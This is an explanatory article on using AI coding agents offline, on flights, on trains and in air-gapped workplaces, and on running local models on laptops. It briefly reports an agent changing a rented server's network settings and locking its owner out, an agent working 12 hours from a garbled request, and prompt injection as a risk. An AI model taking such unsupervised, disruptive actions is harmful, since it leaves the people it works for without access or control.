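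A programmer on a flight without a connection can best use the time for work that an agent speeds up least, such as deciding what a feature should do or reading a design. Writing code by hand may make more sense if a customer needs the feature as soon as the plane lands, or if the programmer wants the practice. Reading a colleague's change is possible only if it is already on the laptop.

### Calm and concentration

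Some programmers enjoy working without AI. In *Coding without LLMs*, a professional who had been using AI for at least 80% of their code at work describes writing a small program by hand for a blog post. They wrote it in Zig, which they hadn't used for months. They were rusty on the syntax and their code didn't compile at first. These difficulties were much like the ones Sam and Anand had while flying, but the programmer felt "a sense of calm and peace".

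This programmer had chosen to work by hand, could still search the documentation and had no customer waiting. The same gap in memory is harder to bear on a plane with a deadline. The developer who wrote *I'm Coding by Hand* also chose to work by hand, spending three months at a coding retreat in Brooklyn, mostly without AI, after two years of building AI agents at a company in Barcelona.

A lack of internet can also help with concentration. In Continue's post *Code Offline with Context Engineering*, a commuter on BART, the San Francisco area's rail network, says that work normally "grinds to a halt" without a connection. On underground stretches, though, the commuter wasn't tempted to follow one search result to the next. The commuter used a local model and wrote a specification before each journey, so the benefit may have come partly from the planning. Continue makes the software that the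 post recommends.

All of this evidence is anecdotal, and nobody timed the work or compared it with a similar day online. People who coded through a flight without trouble, or who closed the laptop and watched a film, had little reason to write about it. Employees of secure workplaces may not be allowed to describe their work. The accounts also come mainly from people with blogs, who usually have a good connection to return to. One exception is a principal engineer at Thomson Reuters who lives in the Himalayan foothills, where network and power cuts are routine. Le Fil IA's *Programmer depuis l'Himalaya avec un agent d'IA hors ligne* (2026), a machine-written summary of the engineer's article, says that even with a local model, installing a new package or searching the web still requires a connection.

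*Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 119 software practitioners. One of its ten questions about addiction-like behaviour asked how often they became irritable when AI was unavailable, for example because the internet was down. Respondents reported addiction-like behaviour less often than ordinary reliance on a useful tool. The researchers recruited mainly through a paid survey platform and didn't try to estimate how common the behaviour is among programmers in general.

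### Trains and poor connections

An intermittent connection can be worse than none. Dan Q, who spent part of the two days with a phone balanced against an attic window, called having no internet "annoying, but tolerable" and an intermittent connection "a nightmare". Programs that found a connection at startup would later hang or fail unpredictably. Dan Q was writing about internet use in general, but agents have the same problem.

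An agent doesn't need a fast connection. The fifteen requests in the library example total 435,000 tokens. At about four bytes per token, that is less than two megabytes, roughly the size of one phone photo. But the harness has to reach the server fifteen times, and each response has to arrive complete.

Omnicognate, a user of the discussion site Hacker News, described in January 2026 an earlier attempt to use Claude Code on a train through a phone's hotspot. The connection dropped in every tunnel, and each time it came back, omnicognate had to repair a corrupted file where Claude Code recorded its tool calls. Typing "continue" after an interruption works only if such records are intact. Anthropic's developers had said in the public bug report that they would probably never eliminate the bug completely.

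In early 2026, a user named aathan wrote on Cursor's support forum that the editor was "unusable" on a Southwest flight (*Connection handling during in-flight wifi*). The user wasn't sure whether Cursor or their company's security software was to blame. Someone apparently on Cursor's staff replied that switching wifi off and on at a desk caused similar trouble, and that Cursor was working on it.

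Better wifi on planes will make some of these problems rarer. According to AARP, Alaska Airlines was adding fast satellite wifi to its whole fleet during 2026. Its existing service didn't cover flights to Hawaii, Mexico or Costa Rica, and some planes had only a basic version that couldn't handle large attachments. A steady basic connection could carry an agent's text, but not necessarily the packages a project needs.

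### Leaving the agent on another machine

Programmers who want to keep using the hosted model can run the harness on a computer that stays online and direct it from a laptop or phone. They can use a desktop at home, a rented server or a supplier's cloud session. The work then continues when the laptop is closed or loses its connection, for example in a train tunnel.

Even if the remote machine has a good connection, the loop stops when the agent needs input from a person. In the library example, the agent might ask whether the reminder emails should follow the new rule. If the programmer has just boarded a seven-hour flight without internet access, the agent waits until they land. Some programmers avoid this by letting the agent act without asking permission, but it can then make bigger mistakes before anyone notices.

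An expired login can also stop an agent. In September 2026 a developer travelled around the United States for two weeks, directing Claude Code on a machine at home, mostly from an iPhone. According to *I ran my agents from my phone for two weeks*, the session asked for a new login, which the developer couldn't complete from the phone app. The developer had to get out a laptop, open the home network to outside connections and try several times to get the agent running again. The developer then undid some of the changes because they left the network too exposed.

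An agent can also lock a developer out of a remote server. In *Coding on Vacation* (2026), a developer describes letting Claude Code change the network settings of a rented server without close supervision. The developer lost access and put off trying to regain it until after the holiday. The same mistake would have been easier to fix on a laptop because the owner could still use the keyboard. Anyone who relies on a remote machine should have a second way to access it and test it before leaving.

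### Queueing tasks before departure

A programmer can also give an agent several tasks before a journey and collect the results on arrival. The agent has to run on a machine with a connection, but the programmer doesn't need one while travelling. The tasks have to be clear enough for the agent to finish without a reply from the programmer, and ideally have tests that show whether it succeeded.

Independent tasks suit a queue better than tasks that depend on each other. Suppose each of five tasks has an 80% chance of finishing without help. If they are independent, the programmer can expect four to be finished when the flight lands. If each task needs the result of the one before, the expected number falls to 2.7. The chance that all five finish is about a third (0.8⁵) in both cases.

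An agent can also work from a badly worded request for a long time before anyone corrects it. Willison once used a phone to start an experimental database project in Anthropic's cloud and accidentally typed "delete" in the middle of the request. The agent ran for more than 12 hours before Willison checked it the next day. A stray word matters little in an experiment, but it could do damage if the agent could change a live database.

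The developer who travelled with an iPhone had trouble with vague tasks, because the agent started on tickets (short descriptions of jobs to do) before the developer had finished working them out. The developer fixed this by making the agent wait before it picked up a new ticket. These were side projects, and the developer still keeps a much closer watch on systems that customers use.

A hosted model can also help a programmer prepare for offline work. The BART commuter suggests having a more capable model write the specification before the train leaves. The programmer, or a smaller model, then has to implement it without asking the larger model for revisions. Some travellers have brought a local model with them for this sort of work, as in *Seven Hours, Zero Internet, and Local AI Coding at 40,000 Feet*.

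### Workplaces cut off from the internet

Programmers in some defence, intelligence and infrastructure organisations work on air-gapped networks, which have no internet connection. They can't reach an agent running at home or queue a request in a supplier's cloud. Digital IT News' *The AI Coding Gap* explains that sending classified code to an outside model would be a security violation. Codex and Claude Code can both work with local models, so the article goes too far in saying that every major AI coding tool needs a cloud connection.

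In *Securing Intelligence*, a report for MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue that sensitive organisations should keep AI on isolated networks. They cite a leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT, and warn of hidden biases and of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Isolation is a strong defence against leaks but is less effective against the other two risks, because a model may already be biased when it is installed and an imported document can still contain hidden instructions.

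Packages are a continuing problem for these programmers because they can't download what they need before work and reconnect to the internet in the evening. *An Air Gap Doesn’t Remove the Supply Chain*, by Sonatype, which sells software for checking packages, describes how everything has to enter through a controlled transfer. Replacing a faulty package takes days if an organisation makes transfers every week, but can take three months if it treats them as exceptional. Models also come in as files, and Sonatype reports that classified workplaces are adopting models with published weights because they can't use hosted ones.

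Copying the model file is only part of the work of running a model inside such a network. *AI in the Dark* (Gheorghe-Roman, 2026), a conference talk given in October 2026, described taking an AI service from a demonstration to regular use in an isolated defence environment. It covered the limits of local models, making tool calls work offline and the need for people to oversee the results.

Other workplaces have internet access but don't allow hosted models. The developer on the Bucharest flight had spoken to people at defence contractors, healthcare start-ups and financial technology companies whose legal teams couldn't approve sending code to an outside supplier. These programmers can still read documentation online and download packages, so they lose much less than someone on an air-gapped network.

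A hosted model can sometimes meet strict security requirements. AWS's *Army R&D team uses agentic engineering to build secure, compliant code* describes US Army developers using models in a separate government cloud that the military has approved for certain sensitive work. AWS says an agent there checks code against 286 security rules in two to three hours, down from three weeks, and then gives a report to a person. AWS sells the service and offers no independent measurement. The arrangement requires a connection to that cloud, so it wouldn't help on an air-gapped network.

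Programmers who move from an ordinary company to an air-gapped workplace cannot use hosted agents while they work there, so researchers could test them on arrival and again a year later to see whether any lost skills return. The researchers would have to account for the possibility that people who take such jobs mind working without an agent less than others do.

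## Running a coding agent on one's own laptop

A coding agent can run entirely on a laptop if the programmer has a model with published weights, a runtime, a harness and enough memory. The runtime loads the weights and generates tokens from them, as a supplier's servers do for a hosted model. With a local model, the laptop in the library example would do the work in both columns of the table, and losing the connection at the eighth call would have no effect.

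### Runtime and harness

Raschka installs Ollama, one of several runtimes, downloads a model with one command and sets the harness to send its requests to an address on the laptop. The loop stays the same because the runtime accepts requests in the same format as a supplier's server. Böckeler (2026), in *Viability of local models for coding*, notes that most harnesses use OpenAI's format but Claude Code uses Anthropic's, so it needs a runtime that supports Anthropic's format.

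Running a local model doesn't guarantee that all data stays on the laptop. Raschka had a hosted agent check the code of Qwen Code, Alibaba's harness. The agent found that the harness could send usage data to Alibaba's servers even when the model was local, unless the user switched this off. Codex and Claude Code have similar defaults. These defaults make no difference on a flight, but they could break the rules at a workplace that forbids hosted models.

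### The memory sum

A model's weights consist of numbers called parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, 35 billion parameters take 70 GB, more memory than most laptops have. Quantisation shrinks the file by rounding each parameter to fewer bits. At 4 bits each, the same parameters take 35 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 17.5 billion bytes, or 17.5 GB.

Real files are somewhat larger because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors for undoing the rounding and keep some parameters at higher precision. Böckeler lists Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B-A3B at 22 GB in a 4-bit format, which is about five bits per parameter.

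Rounding also makes the model less accurate. Ellis (2026) reports in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* that endless loops and invented facts appear most often in models compressed to fit a consumer graphics card.

The operating system, the code editor and the programmer's own tests need memory too. On a 48 GB laptop, Böckeler could comfortably run models of 15 to 25 GB, but had to close other applications to run one of nearly 30 GB. On recent Apple laptops the graphics processor can use almost all of the main memory, but in many other laptops it has its own, smaller memory. If the weights don't fit, the runtime may crash or become too slow to use.

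### Why long contexts need more

The runtime also needs memory for the conversation. For each token in the context, the model computes numbers called keys and values, which it uses to relate later tokens to that one. The runtime stores them in a cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token, so the cache grows with the conversation.

According to Qwen's description of Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model released in August 2026, 16 of the model's 64 layers store keys and values for every token. Each of these layers stores four keys and four values per token, each made up of 256 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token takes 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes.

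| Tokens in the context | Cache | Cache plus an 18 GB model |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.5 GB | 18.5 GB |
| 43,000 (the last call in the library example) | 2.8 GB | 20.8 GB |
| 65,536 | 4.3 GB | 22.3 GB |
| 262,144 (the model's normal maximum) | 17.2 GB | 35.2 GB |

The other 48 layers use a fixed amount of memory however long the conversation is. If all 64 layers stored keys and values for every token, the largest cache would be about 69 GB.

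These sums roughly match Microsoft's advice for the same model. Meswani (2026), in *Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local*, says that a 24 GB graphics card can handle up to 64,000 tokens and that longer contexts need 32 GB or more. To fit the full 262,144 tokens into 32 GB, the runtime would have to compress the cache as well or move part of the load to main memory, and Microsoft's software can do both.

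The default token limit may be far too small for an agent. Willison (2026) found in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* that the LM Studio runtime started with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The first request in the library example, at 15,000 tokens, would exceed that. The example would reach a limit of 32,768 at the tenth call, just after the reminder test failed. Böckeler sometimes managed with 32,000 tokens but often needed 64,000.

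### Why three billion active parameters run faster

To generate a token, the processor has to read every parameter it uses from memory, so the speed of the memory limits the speed of the model. Both of Böckeler's laptops can read about 300 GB per second. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so if its file is 17 GB, these laptops can generate at most about 18 tokens a second (300 ÷ 17).

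Qwen3.6 35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. The "A3B" in its name means about three billion parameters are active at a time. At five bits each, these parameters take 1.9 GB, which raises the limit to about 160 tokens a second. Real speeds are lower because the processor also has to read the cache and do calculations.

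The model may use different experts for the next token, so all 35 billion parameters have to stay in memory. Böckeler's 22 GB file takes 0.63 GB per billion parameters, the same as Willison's 17 GB file for the dense Qwen3.8 27B. These file sizes don't support her claim that a mixture-of-experts model needs significantly less memory than a dense one of the same size.

In *Local agentic workflows are getting crazy good*, Sagrista Selles reports 35 to 40 tokens a second from the mixture-of-experts model on a gaming laptop, and about 4.5 from the dense Qwen3.6 27B. The laptop's graphics card has only 16 GB of memory, so part of each model had to run from slower main memory. This slows a dense model more because it reads all its weights for each token.

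In *Qwen 3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, Migdał (2026) recommends the dense model because it is more capable, though slower.

If the model generates 500 tokens for each call in the library example, the fifteen calls produce 7,500 tokens. That takes about three minutes at 40 tokens a second and 28 minutes at 4.5. The laptop also needs time to process the prompt, though the runtime can reuse results for text it has already processed. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can take far longer than writing the answer. At 20 tokens a second, 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each call would add more than an hour.

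### Böckeler's seven-step test

*Experiences with local models for coding* (Böckeler, 2026) describes the results of about four weeks of on-and-off testing by Birgitta Böckeler, a software developer at the consultancy Thoughtworks with over 20 years' experience. She used two Apple laptops, an M3 Max with 48 GB of memory and an M5 Pro with 64 GB, and the harnesses OpenCode and Pi. She judged each model by seven questions, moving on to the next question only if the model passed the previous one.

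| Question | What Böckeler found |
|---|---|
| Does it fit in memory? | Models of about 30 billion parameters fitted on the 48 GB laptop |
| Is it fast enough? | Mostly, but it slowed as conversations grew |
| Can it make tool calls? | Calls often failed, though the models could usually recover |
| Does the code work? | Sometimes, even on small tasks |
| Can it continue a conversation? | Two models broke down after a follow-up message |
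| Can it do a larger task? | One built part of a game, then failed on the more complex logic |
| Is the code good enough? | She did not assess quality in the test tasks |

Some tool calls failed because the model used the wrong parameter name, such as `file.path` where the harness used `filePath`. These names vary between harnesses. For the text to be replaced in a file, Pi uses `old_text`, OpenCode `oldString` and Claude Code `old_string`. Small models are more likely to mix up these names than large ones, which handle the differences easily.

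### Two bar charts

Both of Böckeler's main tasks involved charts. For the first, the agent had to correct the title of an existing bar chart showing messages per poster and sort the bars from highest to lowest. It also had to label every tenth bar with a running percentage. If the first ten bars added up to 240 of 1,000 messages, the tenth bar's label would be 24%. This task needed changes to one or two files.

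Böckeler first worked through it with four models by hand. Qwen Coder Next, with 80 billion parameters, produced a working chart within two and a half minutes on the 64 GB laptop, but the runtime crashed when she sent another message. Google's Gemma 4 26B also got everything right, then filled the screen with text when she asked it to tidy the code. Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 31B sorted the bars without trouble, but she spent 15 minutes going back and forth with them about the percentages.

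The second task was to add a chart of the ten countries that sent the most requests to a website, with all the others grouped as "Other". The agent had to read and change only one file, which Böckeler named in the prompt. She expected this to be easy, but she gave up on several attempts after 8 to 12 minutes. She then pasted the whole file into an ordinary chat with a local model and got a working chart in about six minutes. The model spent most of that time repeating her 450 lines of existing code.

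She also built an automated test that gave the agent one prompt and no corrections.

| Task | Model | Working results |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the message chart | Qwen3.6 35B | 2 of 2 |
| Correct the message chart | Gemma 4 26B | 0 of 3 |
| Add the country chart, 48 GB laptop | Qwen3.6 35B | 2 of 7 |
| Add the country chart, 64 GB laptop | Qwen3.6 35B | All but one |

The automated results for the first chart were the opposite of her manual results, in which Gemma 4 26B did best. In the failed attempts at the second chart, the bars had no country names. A person would have noticed at once and asked for them. The agent could have opened the chart in a browser to check its work, but never did.

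Böckeler could not explain why the same model with the same settings did so much better on the 64 GB laptop. Her best guess was that it might load more experts there, but a model's design normally fixes the number it uses per token. The difference could also be due to chance, because models usually choose among likely tokens at random and can give different answers to the same prompt. If she also ran the test seven times on the second laptop, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in ten. Two or three attempts are too few to rank models.

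### Daily use, and a colleague who codes locally

After the tests, Böckeler used Qwen3.6 35B for her own work. It added entries to her website well and was often good enough for short scripts and small, well-defined changes to existing code. For the game, she had Claude Sonnet, a hosted model, write the plan and the local model write the code.

She got faster results that were as good or slightly better when she switched reasoning off. With it on, the models often looped without making progress. She now uses the local model for small, simple tasks, often after a larger model has planned them. She says local models are still "very far away" from the hosted ones she is used to.

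Böckeler still enjoyed working this way. She reviewed the results more carefully because she trusted the model less, and was less tempted to accept code she didn't understand. Giving strong models a lot of freedom had often caused her extra work later.

Her colleague Jigar Jani does almost all his coding with the same model on a 48 GB MacBook. He works on a real program written in Python and React, a JavaScript library for building user interfaces. Böckeler suspected that local models were worse at JavaScript than at Python, but Jani's experience suggests that JavaScript isn't an insurmountable problem. Jani keeps adding instructions to his harness and uses two tools, Graphify and Understand Anything, that help the model navigate the code. Böckeler tested her models without such additions.

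Jani also stresses careful code review. Böckeler gives no success counts or task times for his work. His case shows that a professional can work mainly with a local model after adapting the setup to one project, but not how much he would gain from a hosted agent.

### Castiel's flight in 2025 and Lerko's in 2026

In *Seven Hours, Zero Internet, and Local AI Coding at 40,000 Feet*, Sebastien Castiel describes using a local coding agent on a 24 GB MacBook Pro during a seven-hour flight in 2025. He had tried several models and harnesses beforehand, and the only combination that worked was OpenCode with OpenAI's gpt-oss, a 13 GB download. In three to four hours he built a simple app for tracking subscriptions such as Netflix. He judged the agent four to five times slower than Claude Code and its code "usually 95% correct". Fixing the other 5% was tedious, partly because buttons sometimes disappeared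 from one version to the next.

Dmitri Lerko's *Running Local LLMs Offline on a Ten-Hour Flight* describes using a much more powerful laptop, a week-old MacBook Pro M5 Max with 128 GB of memory, on a flight from London to Las Vegas in April 2026. Lerko ran Gemma 4 31B and a model the article calls "Qwen 4.6 36B", almost certainly Qwen3.6 35B.

Lerko built a tool for analysing two years of cloud spending at the travel company loveholidays. The tool had its own interface and revealed patterns that had been hard to find in the standard reports. Lerko also processed about four million tokens on smaller jobs such as reorganising code and writing documentation. For narrowly defined work, Lerko found the results comparable to those from hosted models. A few prompts sent the model into an endless loop that Lerko had to stop by hand, and responses slowed noticeably once the context passed 100,000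 tokens.

Both travellers had trouble with power and heat. Castiel's seat socket didn't supply enough power, so he sometimes had to stop to let the battery charge. Lerko's laptop drew 70 to 80 watts while the seat supplied 60, and under sustained load the battery lost about 1% a minute. A blanket and pillow protected Lerko's knees but made the laptop even hotter.

The laptop was probably unplugged when its battery lost 1% a minute. If the battery held 100 watt-hours, about the most that airlines usually let passengers carry without permission, that rate would mean a net loss of 60 watts. With the socket supplying 60 watts and the laptop drawing the average of 71.5 that Lerko recorded, the battery would lose only 11.5% an hour, though it would still run out before the end of a ten-hour flight.

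Part of the power shortfall came from using an iPhone cable. In the hotel, Lerko's charger delivered 60 watts through that cable and 94 through a MacBook cable. The airline advertises 70 watts per seat, so the MacBook cable could have reduced the battery loss to about 1.5% an hour.

Local agents had become more useful between the two flights. Castiel made a simple practice app, while Lerko made something for work. But Lerko also had more than five times as much memory, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the models. The limits on power hardly changed, because a faster chip under a heavier load can use at least as much electricity as a slower one.

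### Small jobs for experienced programmers

Georgi Gerganov, who created the widely used runtime llama.cpp, uses Qwen3.6-27B almost every day for "small mundane tasks" in maintaining software, according to a comment reproduced by Willison (2026). He runs it on a powerful desktop Mac or a machine with a large gaming graphics card. He keeps the harness, Pi, as small as possible, with a short set of instructions. He says he would use the model more if he spent less time reviewing other people's pull requests. Gerganov knows far more about running local models than most programmers do, so his success may be hard to copy.

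In *Running local models is good now*, Boykis (2026) estimates, without measuring, that agents running on a 2022 Mac with 64 GB of memory reach roughly 75% of the accuracy and speed of the best hosted models. Boykis used Gemma 4 26B to turn a Python script into a project of five or six modules and to write tests.

Raschka ran Qwen3.6 35B on a recent Mac mini and measured about 40 tokens a second, with memory use of up to 30 GB at a context of 50,000 words or tokens. He then tested the model on five small problems in three harnesses. It solved four in Qwen Code, which Alibaba designed for its models, and all five in Codex and Claude Code. Five problems are too few to show which harness is best, but the results suggest that programmers can stay with one they know.

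The number of tokens varied widely by harness, with Claude Code using the most and Codex the fewest. In one run, Claude Code sent the model about 578,000 input tokens over 25 turns and got 4,500 back. This much input lengthens the wait on a laptop and would raise the bill for a hosted model. Raschka finds local models sufficient for many tasks, but still mainly uses Codex and Claude Code with hosted models.

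### The models of autumn 2026

Qwen3.8 27B, released in August 2026, gave better results but ran more slowly. Willison connected it to Pi and asked how sign-in worked in Datasette, a large open-source program. The agent read several files and gave a solid answer. It then wrote and tested a program to turn the record of that session into a readable document.

By default, it reasons at great length. A drawing of a pelican on a bicycle took 21 minutes on one of Willison's machines, and just over two minutes with reasoning off. But the quicker drawing was worse, and a small web tool it built for Willison without reasoning had its boxes in the wrong place. Qwen warns that less reasoning can lead to more failed attempts in agent work and end up taking longer. Böckeler's experience with the older model therefore may not hold for this one, and it is probably better to start with reasoning set low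 than turned off.

*Qwen 3.8* (2026), from the newsletter Pedal Assist Coding, rates the model's code between that of Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, two of Anthropic's smaller models. But on a desktop Mac with 64 GB of memory, some work took 15 to 20 times as long as with Sonnet.

Runtimes can recover some of the speed by using a method that needs less computation to predict several tokens ahead, then checking them together with the full model, so that each reading of the weights can produce more than one token. In Willison's test on a small Nvidia desktop computer, this raised the speed by about 72%. Microsoft's software uses a similar technique and connects the model to GitHub Copilot, so programmers can keep a familiar tool when they go offline.

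By November, Qwen3.8 27B had a rival of about the same size, Nanbeige4.3-33B, from a Chinese recruitment company. *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that both models scored 20 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability. Nanbeige solved 30% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 6% for Qwen, but Qwen led by 15% to 11% on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test.

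Qwen generated an average of 110,000 tokens per task on the index, and Nanbeige generated 158,000. At 25 tokens a second, generating 110,000 tokens takes 73 minutes. A laptop that loses 1% of its battery a minute would use almost three-quarters of a full charge in that time.

Laptops with less memory have fewer good options. In December, Artificial Analysis tested MiniCPM5, a Chinese model with 15 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the model would take 7.5 GB, though real files are larger. It scored 11, well below the two larger models.

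### How far behind hosted models

The makers of small models can make the gap look smaller than it is. Qwen reports that Qwen3.8 27B scored 61.7 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairs to real software, and that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.4. But Qwen corrected faulty tasks before testing its own model and used Anthropic's published score for Opus, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Qwen also reports a score of 73.0 for its model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Artificial Analysis found 6% on version 4.0. Because the versions differ, the lower score doesn't mean Qwen's figure is wrong, but a high score on an older test is a poor guide to how a model will do on harder work.

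In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on a single top gaming graphics card matched the best hosted models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real gap might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. A year later, Willison thought Qwen3.8 27B would have competed with the best hosted models of August 2025.

A one-year gap matters more than it sounds because it includes the November 2025 jump in hosted agents' reliability, and those agents have improved further since. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing a game after he asked it to make the game more fun, and none of the local users describes anything similar.

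Epoch AI gives a smaller average gap, four months in early 2026, between the best hosted models and the best models with published weights. That figure includes models far too large for a laptop. The largest Qwen 3.8 model has 2.4 trillion parameters, which would take up 1,200 GB at 4 bits each.

### What to use it for and what to bring

A local model can handle short scripts, tests, documentation, questions about existing code and small changes to files that the programmer can name. It is less suitable for vague requests, complex logic or work that requires searching a large project. The library repair is somewhere in between. The programmer could point the agent to `fines.py` and its tests, but nobody knew beforehand that `reminders.py` relied on the same rule. A local agent would have to interpret the failed test and find the second file.

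At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a laptop for ten hours at 75 watts costs 15 cents. The main expense is a laptop with enough memory, and 48 GB is sensible for a 35-billion-parameter model with a long context. Ellis says that a professional graphics card paid for itself in two or three months, but in a software business that had steady work for it. Ellis still doesn't trust the model to work unsupervised. For someone who flies a few times a year, the time spent waiting and checking may matter more than the money saved on tokens.

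Almost everything has to be on the laptop before departure. A 22 GB model takes about two and a half hours to download at 20 megabits per second, so a download started at the airport may not finish in time. Lerko also brought the 100 most common Docker images, which are ready-made environments for running software, as well as programming languages and the packages needed to build websites. A programmer will also need the project's own packages and documentation, and any plan that a hosted model has written.

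On the journey, Lerko kept each session to one problem and saved long plans in files that the model could reread. This avoided having the model summarise long conversations, which was very slow on the laptop.

A programmer can best find out what is missing by switching off the wifi at home and finishing one real task, including the tests. They should set the context limit to at least 64,000 tokens, try a low reasoning setting and use the charger and cable they plan to take. Half an hour of this should show whether the laptop gets too hot to hold and how quickly the battery runs down.
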